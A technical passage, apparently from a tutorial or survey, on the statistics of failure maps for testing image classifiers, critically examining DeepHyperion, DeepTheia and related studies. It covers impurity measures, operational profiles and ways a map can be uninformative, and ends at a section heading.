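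A scan can also compare a region's errors with what the classifier's own confidence implies. *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (2016) looks for subgroups in which the outcomes differ from the predicted probabilities, and its method can be adapted to search for regions with more errors than those probabilities imply. If the softmax value of the chosen label averages 0.95 in a region, about 5% of the labels should be wrong, so an error rate of 30% would stand out. The same error rate would not stand out if the average confidence were 0.7. The overconfident region is usually more urgent, because a system that passes uncertain images to a person would not catch the errors there.

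### Variants of the same image

All these calculations treat the images in a cell as independent, but generated images seldom are. If a search shifts a few points on the outline of a misclassified 5, the classifier will probably misclassify the result too. Twenty failing variants of two original digits are therefore much weaker evidence than 20 failing digits by different writers. Counting the variants as 20 observations gives a lower bound of 0.84 on the cell's failure probability, which is high enough to mark the cell, while counting them as two gives a lower bound of 0.34, which is too low.

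The truth usually lies between these two figures. Survey statisticians use a formula for samples that come in groups of m related observations:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two images in the same group. For 20 failures in two groups of ten, it gives:

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of images | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.84 |
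| 0.1 | 10.5 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.34 |

The cell would keep its mark only if ρ were below about 0.2. Two groups are too few to estimate ρ, but a tester can estimate it from all the cells together if the search recorded which original each variant came from.

The DeepHyperion figures suggest how much this could matter. With rotation and boldness as axes, an average run produced 7,292 failing digits from at most 800 starting images, or about nine per image. Pooling more runs doesn't help much, because every run draws its starting images from the same 892 fives in the test set. DeepTheia's runs on photographs overlap less, because each drew 100 images from a class with up to 1,300. Ten runs could together start from about 700 different photographs.

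A simple safeguard is to count originals as well as images and to require at least eight different originals before marking a cell. In a scan test, the tester should shuffle whole families of variants instead of single images. Shuffling single images scatters related failures across the map, which makes almost any cluster of variants look significant.

Real images can also be related, such as consecutive frames of a video or several digits written by one person. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) models each classification as an independent draw from a stable pattern of use, but when a car's camera records the same lorry for ten seconds, the frames are not independent.

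### Failure rate under search and failure rate in use

Because an illumination search favours images close to failure, its images are concentrated in the difficult parts of each cell. In a hypothetical cell, 60 of 80 generated images might fail but only 2 of 100 real ones. Both rates can be accurate, since 75% is the failure rate for images the search generates and 2% is the rate a user would experience. Zohdinasab and colleagues interpret a dark border to mean that any input in the cell is very likely to cause a misbehaviour, but their counts support this only for inputs produced by the same search.

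Even an accurate failure rate for real images doesn't show how much a cell matters, since that also depends on how often such images occur. Engineers call the distribution of inputs in actual use the operational profile. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the space of inputs into cells and calculate the probability that the next input causes a misclassification:

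λ = Σ_i Op_i · λ_i

Op_i is the share of real inputs that fall in cell i, and λ_i is the failure probability there. In this invented case, a classifier has a dramatic weakness and a mild one:

| Group of images | Share of real images | Failure probability | Failures per 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell A | 0.1% | 90% | 9 |
| Cell B | 60% | 2% | 120 |
| All other cells | 39.9% | 0.5% | 20 |
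| Total | 100% | 1.49% | 149 |

Cell B causes 13 times as many failures as cell A, but A would get a dark border and B would look harmless. Repairing A completely would lower the overall failure rate from 1.49% to 1.40%, while halving the rate in B would lower it to 0.89%. The priority could change if the failures differ in severity. Zhao and colleagues give the example of traffic lights, where labelling a red light green is dangerous and other mistakes only affect performance. To account for this, a tester can multiply each term of the sum by the severity of a failure.

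Weighting cells by usage can also change the estimated failure rate on real data. Zhao and colleagues used an autoencoder to compress MNIST digits to eight numbers, then estimated how common each part of that space was from the density of the data. Across the 170,000 cells with the highest estimated usage, the plain average failure probability was 0.107, but the average weighted by usage was 0.037, so the classifier did worse in the less common cells. For CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the two figures were nearly equal, at 0.238 and 0.234. The longer version of the study, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), notes that the plain average equals the failure rate in use only if all cells are equally common.

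The weighted figures are only as accurate as the profile. The researchers assumed that their data set represented actual use, but acknowledged that it may not, because developers often collect equal numbers of each class. Estimating a profile doesn't require labeled images, so the office in the earlier example could run a month of scanned digits through the feature extractor and count how many land in each cell.

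Counting logged inputs gives an uncertain estimate of how often a rare cell is used. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses systems built from language models, handles this uncertainty with the imprecise Dirichlet model. If m of M logged inputs fall in a cell, the model puts the cell's usage share between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is a fixed prior weight. With 1,000 logged images and s = 2, a cell that never appears in the log could still have a usage share of up to 0.2%. If its failure probability is 90%, it could add up to 0.18 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

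Zhao and colleagues also calculate how uncertainty in the two factors carries over to their product. Assuming that the estimates are independent, cell i adds this variance to the total:

E[λ_i]² · V[Op_i] + E[Op_i]² · V[λ_i] + V[λ_i] · V[Op_i]

Suppose the usage shares in the table come from 1,000 logged images, and the failure probabilities from 20 labelled images in cell A and 500 in cell B. Cell A then contributes 0.09 percentage points with a standard error of 0.09, and nearly all of that error comes from the usage share. Cell B contributes 1.2 points with a standard error of 0.38, nearly all from the failure probability. The tester should therefore log more unlabelled images to improve the estimate for A and label more images from B to improve the estimate for B.

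Some difficulties remain even with a good profile. Zhao and colleagues made their cells small enough that all images in a cell should share a true label, and they assumed that inputs were spread evenly within each cell. The 625 cells of a DeepTheia map are much larger, so the real images in a cell may lie in a different part of it than the test images do. For cells without labelled data, Zhao and colleagues took the classifier's majority answer as the true label. They pointed out that this goes wrong where the classifier performs very badly, which is where a failure map is most needed. For cells they could not evaluate, they suggested a worst-case failure probability of 1. If the evaluated cells cover 99% of use, this adds one percentage point to the estimate, which is a large amount for an accurate classifier.

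The same classifier can also have different failure rates for different users. Language models illustrate this. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) varied the assumed mix of two reading tests and found that the inferred reliability of OpenAI's GPT-4o changed clearly, while Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5's stayed fairly stable. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one test and 55.2% on the other. A simple weighted average of these scores falls from 87% to 59% as the share of the harder test rises from 10% to 90%. These mixes were illustrative and did not measure what people use the model for.

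### Filled cells and average cell impurity

Zohdinasab and colleagues use two numbers to summarise a whole map. The number of filled cells, those with at least one image, measures how much of the map the images cover. The average cell impurity (ACI) measures how well the cells separate failures from successes:

ACI = (1/F) Σ_i [1 − p_i² − (1 − p_i)²] = (1/F) Σ_i 2p_i(1 − p_i)

F is the number of filled cells and p_i is the misbehaviour probability of cell i. Each term is the probability that two images drawn at random from the cell, with replacement, are one failure and one success. It is 0 if all the images in the cell have the same outcome and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half of them fail.

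Features that scatter similar images across the map can fill many cells, so a higher count is not always better. If 1,300 photographs landed in the 625 cells at random, they would fill about 547, roughly twice as many as the pizza photographs filled on the ResNet50 map. Zohdinasab and colleagues attributed the weakened digit classifier's high count to such scattering and concluded that coverage has to be read together with impurity.

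A low ACI doesn't prove that a map is informative either, because it can also come from a low base failure rate or from small cells. Suppose images fall into cells at random, with n in each, and every image fails with probability q. The share of failures in a cell then has mean q and variance q(1 − q)/n, so the average of its square is q² + q(1 − q)/n. The expected impurity is

2(q − q² − q(1 − q)/n) = 2q(1 − q)(1 − 1/n)

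The factor 1 − 1/n is there because two draws from the same cell pick the same image with probability 1/n, and an image always agrees with itself. When n is 1, this happens every time, so a cell with one image has zero impurity whether its image failed or not. These are the values that random cells would produce:

| Base failure rate | 1 image per cell | 2 images | 5 images | 20 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
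| 1% | 0 | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.048 | 0.076 | 0.090 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.250 | 0.400 | 0.475 |

An ACI of 0.02 would be excellent for a classifier that fails on half of the images but no better than chance for one that fails on 1%. When the cells differ in size, the tester replaces 1/n with its average over the filled cells. If 40% of the filled cells hold one image and the rest hold ten, that average is 0.46, so random cells would score 54% of 2q(1 − q). In the ImageNet maps, about 40% of the filled cells held a single image with either extractor. This makes the comparison between the two extractors fairer, but the single-image cells still lower both scores.

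A useful map can even score worse than chance on ACI. The four-cell map of thick, thin, upright and slanted digits isolated a group with a 60% failure rate, yet its ACI is 0.144, worse than the average of 0.094 for random cells of the same sizes. This is because the cell with 60% failures has an impurity of 0.48, and the plain average gives its 60 images as much weight as the 400 thick, upright digits. Weighting each cell by its number of images lowers the score to 0.056, below the corresponding chance level of 0.095. The weighted version can never exceed 2q(1 − q), because dividing a set of images into cells cannot raise its weighted impurity. A tester who publishes an ACI should therefore also give the base failure rate, the cell sizes and the weighted version.

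## Comparing learned axes with axes defined by people

With DeepTheia, people don't have to define the axes, but the axes it learns have no names. Zohdinasab and colleagues report that the learned axes outperformed expert-defined ones on handwritten digits. They compared them with three pairs of axes from the DeepHyperion study, so the result depends partly on how good those axes were.

### How people chose the digit axes

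For DeepHyperion, Zohdinasab and colleagues used open coding, a method from qualitative research in which people tag material with labels they make up as they go. Three of the researchers started with a pilot of 30 MNIST images, each rating 20 so that every image had two raters. They named the properties that seemed to matter and rated each from −2 to 2, for example from a very thin stroke to a very thick one. Then they met to discuss ratings that differed by more than one step. The pilot produced boldness, smoothness and discontinuity, and the researchers added rotation at the meeting. They then rated another 600 images, with one rater per image.

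A map also needs a formula for each property. The researchers tried several and kept the one whose values correlated best with the ratings of all 630 images:

| Property | Formula | Agreement in the pilot | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boldness | Number of pixels above 127 | 100% | 0.67 |
| Discontinuity | Total distance between consecutive sections of the digit | 100% | 0.90 |
| Rotation | Slope of the straight line that best fits the non-black pixels | None measured | 0.43 |
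| Smoothness | Average angle of the curves in the vector drawing | 66% | 0.05 |

They dropped smoothness because people found it hard to judge and no formula captured it. The 66% agreement is even weaker than it looks, because two ratings counted as agreeing if they were at most one step apart on a five-step scale. Two people picking at random would agree that closely 52% of the time.

The other formulas passed because their correlations were statistically significant, but with 630 images, a correlation of only about 0.08 is enough for that. Based on the squared correlations, the formulas account for 81% of the variance in the ratings for discontinuity, 45% for boldness and only 18% for rotation. A digit that looks upright to a person can therefore land in a cell for digits that lean left.

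These figures may understate how well the formulas work on the maps. The researchers rated a random mix of MNIST digits, but their maps contain only fives. A 1 has fewer light pixels than an 8 written with the same pen, so pixel counts are a poor measure of boldness across digits but probably a better one within a single digit. The researchers did not publish separate correlations for the fives.

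For the simulated car, four assessors rated 440 roads in the same way. The formulas chosen to measure the sharpness of turns, the complexity of the road and the range of directions had correlations of between 0.58 and 0.66 with these ratings.

### What the named axes revealed

The maps of rotation and boldness showed that the classifier often fails on thin digits that lean left. A developer can act on that description without further analysis, for instance by asking ten people to write such digits. People could not follow a similar request based on a learned axis, such as writing a five whose first principal component lies between 3 and 4.

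On the map of discontinuity and boldness, the failures included thin digits with broken strokes and bold fives that can pass for a 6 or a 9 because part of the stroke closes into a circle. Neither axis measures circles, and the researchers noticed them by looking at the images in the cells. A tester can do that just as well on a map with learned axes.

An axis's name can also mislead if it doesn't match the formula. One of the driving axes is the car's mean lateral position, which Zohdinasab and colleagues define as its average distance from the centre of the lane. But they interpret low values on the map to mean that the car drives close to the edge. Either the definition or the interpretation must be backwards, and a reader who relied on the definition would draw the opposite conclusion from theirs about which roads are dangerous.

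### Learned and human-defined axes on the digit 5

In the DeepTheia study, Zohdinasab and colleagues ran each tool ten times, for an hour each time, and drew every map on a 25 × 25 grid. Both tools altered digits in the same way. The researchers also mapped the test images without search. The table shows the results for the strong classifier. For the generated images, the values are averages over the ten runs. The summed impurity is the number of filled cells multiplied by the ACI.

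| Axes | Test images: filled cells | Test images: ACI | Test images: summed impurity | Generated images: filled cells | Generated images: ACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity and boldness | 93 | 0.006 | 0.56 | 269.2 | 0.070 |
| Rotation and boldness | 217 | 0.007 | 1.52 | 288.6 | 0.031 |
| Rotation and discontinuity | 88 | 0.005 | 0.44 | 279.2 | 0.083 |
| Learned from the strong classifier | 225 | 0.004 | 0.90 | 262.5 | 0.028 |
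| Learned from VGG16 | 272 | 0.008 | 2.18 | 346.3 | 0.052 |

The strong classifier's own features gave the lowest ACI on both sets of images, as their direct connection to its errors would suggest.

The differences on the test images are too small to rank the axes. The strong classifier made 89 errors on all ten digits, so it probably made about eight on the fives, in which case at most eight cells can contain both a failure and a success. The ACI also depends heavily on where each error lands. A single error adds 0.5 to the summed impurity if it shares a cell with one correctly labelled image, but only 0.04 if it shares a cell with 49. Moving one error from a cell of 50 images to a cell of two would raise the ACI of the strong classifier's map from 0.004 to 0.006, level with the map of discontinuity and boldness and behind the map of rotation and discontinuity.

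Dividing by the number of filled cells also favours maps that spread the images out. The map of discontinuity and boldness has a lower summed impurity than the strong classifier's map, 0.56 against 0.90. Its ACI is higher because it fills only 93 cells, while the classifier's map fills 225. With 225 filled cells, the same sum would give an ACI of 0.0025. The maps with discontinuity probably fill few cells because many fives have no gaps, or only tiny ones, and end up in the same few columns.

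However, the sums don't show that the human-defined axes are better. They favour maps with a few large cells, where an error among many correct images hardly counts. Weighting each cell's impurity by its number of images would avoid both problems, but about eight errors would still be too few for a reliable ranking.

The generated images include far more failures, so random variation matters less. But each search selects images to keep and alter using its own map, so different axes lead to different images. In the DeepHyperion study, for example, Zohdinasab and colleagues used the same classifier, computing time (one hour) and method of altering digits for each pair of axes. They obtained an average of 7,292 failing digits with rotation and boldness, and 1,163 with rotation and discontinuity.

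The chance level of the ACI rises with the classifier's failure rate, which the DeepTheia study does not report for the generated sets. The difference between an ACI of 0.028 on one set and 0.083 on another may therefore reflect different failure rates as much as different axes.

A fairer test would combine the images from all the searches and place the same set on every map, so that only the axes differed. Zohdinasab and colleagues have released their code and data, so other researchers could run this test.

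Even at face value, the results on generated images don't show that the learned axes are clearly better. Compared with rotation and boldness, the strong classifier's features have a slightly lower ACI but fill fewer cells, while VGG16's features fill more cells but have a much higher ACI. VGG16's features do better on both measures than the two pairs that include discontinuity. Which human-defined axes are used matters more than whether the axes are human-defined or learned, since the ACI of the three human-defined pairs ranges from 0.031 to 0.083.

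Zohdinasab and colleagues draw more favourable conclusions than their numbers support. They describe VGG16's ACI of 0.052 as comparable to the 0.031 for rotation and boldness, with a p-value above 0.05. The published spreads are ±0.007 and ±0.005. If these are standard deviations over ten runs, a t-test gives a p-value far below 0.001. If they are standard errors, the p-value is still about 0.025. The researchers used the Mann–Whitney U-test, which compares the ranks of the runs, but such a large gap is unlikely to be non-significant under that test.

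They also state that the strong classifier's features always had a significantly lower ACI, with a large effect. The features' ACI was 0.028 ± 0.004, compared with 0.031 ± 0.005 for rotation and boldness. The same t-test on these rounded figures gives a p-value of about 0.16, although the unrounded figures could give one just below 0.05.

### Photographs of pizzas and teddies

For ImageNet there is no human-defined map to compare with, so Zohdinasab and colleagues could only compare features from ResNet50, the classifier under test, with features from VGG16:

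| Class and extractor | Training images: filled cells | Training images: ACI | Generated images: filled cells | Generated images: ACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza, ResNet50 | 276 | 0.048 | 146.4 | 0.021 |
| Pizza, VGG16 | 272 | 0.039 | 185.4 | 0.011 |
| Teddy, ResNet50 | 229 | 0.100 | 163.9 | 0.061 |
| Teddy, VGG16 | 251 | 0.052 | 159.2 | 0.047 |

VGG16 had the lower ACI in all four comparisons. For digits, by contrast, the classifier's own features gave an ACI about half as high as VGG16's. This may be because VGG16 learned from photographs, so its features suit pizzas better than handwritten digits, but one digit class and two classes of photographs are too few to tell. The researchers' summary that external extractors were "superior or comparable" to internal ones does not fit the ACI for digits.

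The same summary reports that learned axes generally give an ACI below 0.04 and more than 200 filled cells. Leaving out the weakened digit classifier, whose map was much worse, only one of the six sets of results for generated images meets both conditions, the digit map from the strong classifier's features. All four ImageNet maps have fewer than 200 filled cells, and both teddy maps have an ACI above 0.04. The averages over the six are 0.037 and 211 cells, so the summary's figures may describe averages, though they aren't labeled that way.

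These results show that DeepTheia can make a map without axes defined by people, but not that axes defined by people would have done worse. A tester could measure each photograph's average brightness, its sharpness or the share of the frame that the pizza takes up, then test how well a map of two such properties separates the failures. These properties might be poor axes, but they would provide a baseline, and people would know what each axis measures.

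### Do the images in a cell look alike?

A learned map could be readable even without named axes if people could see what the images in a cell have in common. Zohdinasab and colleagues tested part of this with two surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They picked ten cells at random from a digit map and ten from an ImageNet map, using the best extractor for each.

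Each question showed two groups of four images, one from a single cell and the other from different cells at least nine steps apart. Participants chose the group whose images were more alike or answered that there was no difference. An extra question showed the same group twice, and the researchers accepted only people who noticed. They collected 40 completed surveys for each data set.

| Images | Chose the group from one cell | Chose the mixed group | No difference |
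|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 78.25% | 4.00% | 18.50% |
| Photographs | 78.25% | 8.75% | 13.00% |

The figures for digits add up to 100.75%, so at least one of them is slightly wrong. The error doesn't affect the main finding, because people guessing among the three answers would have chosen the group from one cell about a third of the time.

The result shows that nearby images on the map tend to look alike, but the researchers didn't ask participants why the classifier failed on them. Suppose a cell contains four narrow fives that lean to the right, and the classifier fails on them because of a small gap in the stroke. Everyone would agree that the four look alike, so the cell would count as a success in the survey, but most people would probably mention the slant if asked for the cause. The researchers also drew the cells at random, not from the failure regions, so some may have contained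 few failures or none.

The survey's design also made the task easier than reading a map. The mixed groups came from distant cells, but a tester describing a failure region has to distinguish it from neighbouring cells where the classifier does well. A harder survey would compare a failing cell with its neighbours.

Some of the similarity may come from the search instead of the axes. If two images in a cell are altered versions of the same photograph, people will find them alike regardless of what the axes measure. Each ImageNet search started from only 100 photographs, so this could have happened often. The researchers could rule out this explanation by using only real photographs or by taking every image in a group from a different original.

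The survey didn't include cells from DeepHyperion-CS either, so it can't show whether learned cells are easier or harder to recognise than cells with named axes. Zohdinasab's doctoral thesis presents the same survey under the heading "Understandability". The journal article calls it "Cohesiveness", which better describes what it measured.

To test whether people understand a failure region, a researcher could show them images from it next to images the classifier labelled correctly and ask them to describe the difference. Other people would then use the description to predict which new images the classifier will get wrong. If they did no better than chance, the description would be useless, even if the images in the region looked similar.

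### Named properties as explanations of errors

Axes with names don't guarantee useful explanations. In their 2023 study of explanations, Zohdinasab and colleagues showed software engineering researchers ten misclassified fives from MNIST and asked them to select any explanation that could account for the mistake. Each image came with three:

- its boldness, rotation and discontinuity, as measured for a failure map with human-defined axes
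- a heatmap from Integrated Gradients, which scores each pixel's contribution to the classifier's output
- a heatmap from LIME, which scores larger patches of the image

Integrated Gradients compares the image x with a baseline x′, such as an all-black image. It moves from the baseline to the image in small steps, 50 in this study, and adds up how strongly the output F responds to each pixel along the way:

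contribution of pixel i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dt

LIME makes many copies of the image with different patches changed and records the classifier's output for each. It then fits a linear model to the results. Patches with large weights in that model influenced the output most.

The 29 participants gave these answers. The percentages are shares of 290 answers, 29 for each of the ten images, and participants could select more than one explanation:

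| Explanation | Times selected | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Named properties | 71 | 24% |
| Integrated Gradients | 87 | 30% |
| LIME | 64 | 22% |
| None of them | 108 | 37% |

No method convinced people in even a third of the cases, and "none" was the most common answer. But the results varied greatly between images. For one image of a five, 12 participants chose the named properties and 2 chose Integrated Gradients. For the five whose rounded top resembled a nine, 5 chose the named properties and 23 chose Integrated Gradients. The heatmap highlighted the pixels that closed the loop, while boldness, rotation and discontinuity don't describe loops. Smoothness might have come closer, but it was the property that the DeepHyperion researchers could not measure.

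The heatmaps also miss some features. With an all-black baseline, the factor x_i − x′_i is zero for every black pixel, so Integrated Gradients can't highlight a gap in a stroke, which the discontinuity formula measures. This may be one reason people often accepted one type of explanation and not the other. They selected both the named properties and Integrated Gradients in only 24 answers.

The researchers also checked whether the methods sort errors into the same groups. They took 250 misclassified fives and grouped them in two ways, by their cells on failure maps with one to three axes and by clustering their heatmaps. To compare grouping B with grouping A, they calculated

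GS(B, A) = 1 − (1/|B|) Σ_i (1 − Σ_j p_ij²)

Here |B| is the number of groups in B, and p_ij is the share of the images in group i of B that belong to group j of A. The value is 1 if every group in B lies entirely inside one group of A. Because GS(A, B) can differ from GS(B, A), they used the larger of the two.

Across all versions, on digits and text, the average score was 0.65 for Integrated Gradients and 0.64 for LIME. A group of 100 images scores about 0.65 if 77 of them belong to one group in the other method and 23 to another. Rotation alone scored 0.94 with Integrated Gradients, but this probably doesn't show that the heatmaps measure rotation. Rotation was divided into only five intervals, so most images of the digit 5 may fall into the same one, and almost any other grouping would then match it well. Rotation scored at least 0.82 with every version of both heatmap methods, which fits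 this explanation.

The results were better for text. Another 19 participants judged ten positive film reviews that a classifier had labelled negative. The named properties were the numbers of positive words, negative words and verbs. Participants selected these properties in 39% of answers and Integrated Gradients in 66%, and they rejected all the options in only 13%. A review with more negative words than positive ones gives a fairly obvious reason for the mistake, but it is less clear why a certain number of light pixels should make a five look like something else.

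The 24% figure is weaker evidence about failure maps than it appears, because participants saw only three measurements of a single image, without the other images in its cell or the cell's failure rate. A boldness of 60 pixels means little to someone who doesn't know that most fives have 100, but the same person might be convinced by learning that the classifier fails on 80% of digits this thin. The study also didn't check whether correcting the property would correct the label, so a plausible explanation could still be wrong. It didn't include learned axes, so there is no comparable figure for them.

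### Letting the tester name the concepts

With newer image generators, testers can keep the names without finding a formula for each property. *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) lets testers write the concepts they care about as a tree. For a driving system, the tree might divide the vehicle in front into type and colour, type into truck, bus and sedan, and colour into black, green and blue. Testers can also leave a branch open for concepts nobody has thought of.

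The method starts with images that the system handles correctly and a rule the system must follow, such as not accelerating when there is a vehicle within 10 metres in the same lane. An image-editing model then changes one concept at a time and is meant to leave the rest of the image unchanged. If the system breaks the rule on an edited image, a vision-language model compares that image with the original and describes what changed. The method groups descriptions with similar meanings, such as "blue" and "dark blue", and explores the most common ones in the next round.

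In one example, changing the vehicle in front caused failures, and the next rounds traced many of them to trucks and to blue, green and teal vehicles, though the tester's tree did not include teal. The method also found that dust storms caused failures in a network that detects large rocks in pictures of Mars, even though the available data contained no images of dust storms.

Changing one concept in an image gives stronger evidence about the cause of a failure than finding failures close together on a map. If a system brakes for a black car and accelerates when the same car is blue, the colour is a likely cause. But the edit may also have changed something else, such as the car's outline or the brightness of the road, so Mozumder and colleagues checked whether the edited images still met the conditions of the rule. The tester has to choose concepts that don't affect whether the rule applies.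 Turning a school bus into a sedan, for example, would make a rule about stopped school buses irrelevant.

As with clusters of errors, a failure rate can't be inferred from how common a description is among the failures. In the example with the vehicle in front, the group for blue covered 69% of the image pairs, but the editing model may have made most of the cars blue. The next round changes the vehicles only to blue, so it can measure the failure rate for that edit. The researchers edited each of 100 starting images ten times per concept, and the failure rate is the share of failures among the 1,000 results.

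A tester could use *SeFaR*'s named concepts as the rows and columns of a grid, with vehicle type on one axis and colour on the other, although *SeFaR* doesn't produce such a grid itself. The grid would be as clearly labelled as DeepHyperion's maps and wouldn't need a formula for "truck". It could still miss faults that neither the tester nor the vision-language model could name. A learned map can contain such faults without anyone naming them, so the tester can use learned axes to find a suspicious group of images and then edit one concept at a time to test possible causes.

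It may also become possible to name the learned features themselves. *CFM* (2026) splits the features of a CLIP network into 8,192 named concepts and uses only 12 for each patch of an image. The researchers checked the concepts in a user study and evaluated the accuracy of the names. A tester could use two of these concepts as axes instead of two principal components. However, most concepts will be absent from most images, so nearly all the images could fall in the cell where both values are zero.

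## When a map is uninformative and how to detect it

A failure map is uninformative if using an image's cell to predict whether the classifier will fail on it works no better than predicting the base failure rate for every image. Such a map may still look interesting, because when most cells hold only a few images, some will have high failure rates by chance.

Failures that look random on one pair of axes can form a clear region on another, so an uninformative map doesn't prove that the failures have no pattern. The tester also has to find out why the map is uninformative.

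### The weakened digit classifier

The DeepTheia study includes an uninformative map. Zohdinasab and colleagues mapped the digit 5 using the features of the weakened digit classifier, which was only 88.12% accurate because of its very low learning rate. On the test images, this map filled 278 cells and had an ACI of 0.196, while the strong classifier's map filled 225 cells and had an ACI of 0.004. On generated images, the weakened classifier's maps filled an average of 357 cells, with an ACI of 0.169. Most of the filled cells met the marking rule, so the marks did not single out any region.

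The researchers blame poor features, which scatter similar digits over more cells and mix failures with successes. They gave this explanation after Zohdinasab had published the figures in the doctoral thesis. It is plausible, because such a low learning rate probably leaves the network's weights close to their random starting values. But the number of filled cells is weak evidence for it, because VGG16's features, which the researchers consider good, filled almost as many: 272 on the test images and 346 on the generated ones.

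The high ACI may simply reflect the number of errors. With a failure rate of 11.88%, large cells filled at random would have an ACI of 2 × 0.1188 × 0.8812, or about 0.21. The strong classifier made 89 errors across all ten digits, so it could not have scored 0.196 on a map with 278 filled cells, however bad its features were. Even if all 89 errors had been fives and each had shared a cell with exactly one correctly labelled image, the ACI would have been only 0.16.

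The figure of 0.21 is only a rough guide because the test set's 892 fives filled 278 cells, an average of just 3.2 per cell. At a failure rate of 11.88%, the chance level for cells this small is at most 0.144, so the map would have scored worse than chance. However, the accuracy of 88.12% covers all ten digits, and the weakened classifier may fail more often on fives. A failure rate of about 17% on fives would raise the chance level to 0.196 if all the cells were equally full, but the rate would have to be somewhat higher if they weren't. Alternatively, the failures may have been concentrated in cells with few fives, which can push an unweighted average above the chance level.

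The classifier probably failed on too many of the generated images for the map to be informative. If every cell had the same failure rate, an ACI of 0.169 would correspond to a rate of about 9% or 91%. Most of the filled cells had marks, so the true rate was probably closer to 91%. No extractor can produce a map with distinct failure regions if the classifier fails almost everywhere.

To separate the effect of the features from that of the failure rate, a researcher would have to map one classifier's failures with several extractors. These are the published ACI values for the test images:

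| Failures of | Weakened classifier's features | Strong classifier's features | VGG16 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened classifier | 0.196 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Strong classifier | Not reported | 0.004 | 0.008 |

The article doesn't state which classifier the VGG16 map tests, but it is almost certainly the strong one, because the ACI is only 0.008. Neither the article nor the thesis reports the two missing results for the weakened classifier. If VGG16's features gave a much lower ACI for the same failures, the problem would be the weakened classifier's features. If all three extractors stayed near the chance level, the failures might have no visible pattern, in which case a better extractor wouldn't help.

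The experiment would need no new images and little computation. It matters in practice because Zohdinasab and colleagues recommend an external extractor for weak classifiers, but their results don't show that VGG16 produces an informative map of such a classifier's failures.

### Too few failures or too many

An accurate classifier may make too few errors for a map to be informative. The strong digit classifier probably made about eight errors on the 892 fives. If those fives were spread evenly over 225 cells and the errors were random, two errors would still share a cell in about one map in eleven, and more often if some cells held more fives than others. A cell with two errors would therefore be no evidence of a weakness. The typical symptom is a few isolated dark cells that change when the tester adds more images.

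If the tester can't collect or generate more failures, they can replace the outcomes "right" and "wrong" with a graded measure. The fitness from the illumination search, for example, also shows where the classifier comes close to failing. But low fitness is only grounds for suspecting a region until the classifier fails there. The tester can also look for a trend along a whole axis, much as Zhang and colleagues tested whether errors became more frequent as objects fitted a description better. This uses all the images, but it misses a fault that affects only the middle of the axis.

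When nearly every image fails, the map is full of marks. This can happen when the classifier is weak or when the search pushes every image towards failure. The tester can return to real images, limit how far the search may alter them, or map the few successes to see what they have in common.

### A fault along a discarded component

Errors can also depend on a property that PCA has dropped. Suppose a tester has 800 images and splits each of three principal components into "low" and "high", with 100 images in each of the eight combinations. The classifier fails on 2% of the images where component 3 is low and 18% where it is high, whatever the other two components are.

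| Map axes | Failure rates in the four cells | ACI |
|---|---|---|
| Components 1 and 2 | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.180 |
| Components 1 and 3 | 2%, 2%, 18%, 18% | 0.167 |

The usual map, with components 1 and 2, shows no difference in failure rates. The other map shows a ninefold difference, yet its ACI is only slightly lower. ACI can therefore be a poor guide to which pair of axes is better, especially when the classifier gets most images in every cell right.

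One sign of this problem is a map whose cells each contain many inputs but all have failure rates near the base rate. The tester can then map other pairs of components or check whether the full feature vector predicts the failures. *Utilizing Network Properties to Detect Erroneous Inputs* (2020) did the latter with a linear support vector machine, which separates two groups with a flat boundary. It found that the internal activations of three pretrained image classifiers could broadly separate erroneous inputs from correctly processed ones. The erroneous inputs included corrupted images, deliberately manipulated images and images of unknown classes as well as ordinary misclassifications, so the result may overstate how easily ordinary misclassifications can be detected.

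If such a linear classifier predicts failures on fresh images and the map doesn't, the map has lost the information, either through PCA or through the division into cells. If neither predicts them, the feature vectors may not contain that information, or the tester may have too few failures to learn from.

Sometimes a single feature is enough to identify images with a high error rate. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) lists conditions under which a classifier's error rate rises. For photographs labelled "cougar", the error rate was 61% when feature 1469 was below 0.6376, compared with about 34% overall if the increase printed in the paper is in percentage points. In a network with well over a thousand features, the principal components can easily give almost no weight to such a feature, so a map based on them may not show where the failures are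 concentrated.

### Cells of the wrong size

A grid that is too fine or too coarse can also make a map uninformative. If the cells are too small, the rates of neighbouring cells jump between 0% and 100%. If they are too large, a cell can hide a fault, and the map can look the same as when a fault lies along a discarded component. The tester can tell these cases apart by using a finer grid, which reveals the fault only if a large cell was hiding it.

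ACI can't determine the best cell size because it favours small cells. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that a score for how uniform a slice is may similarly favour many small slices over a few large ones. They consider this desirable because small slices can separate different faults, such as errors on young blonde men and errors on blonde men with rosy cheeks. That argument is weaker for a failure map because each cell also needs enough images to estimate a failure rate.

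Single-image cells are the extreme case, and they make up about 40% of the filled cells in DeepTheia's ImageNet maps. If that share applies to the map of real pizza photographs with ResNet50 features, about 110 of its 276 filled cells hold one photograph each. Leaving them out would raise the ACI from 0.048 to 0.080 for pizzas and from 0.100 to 0.167 for teddies. But those 110 photographs are only about 8% of the roughly 1,300 in the pizza class, so most pizza photographs share a cell with at least one other. The tester can merge sparse cells with their neighbours, as long as the merging rule doesn't depend on which images failed.

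### Wrong labels and invalid images

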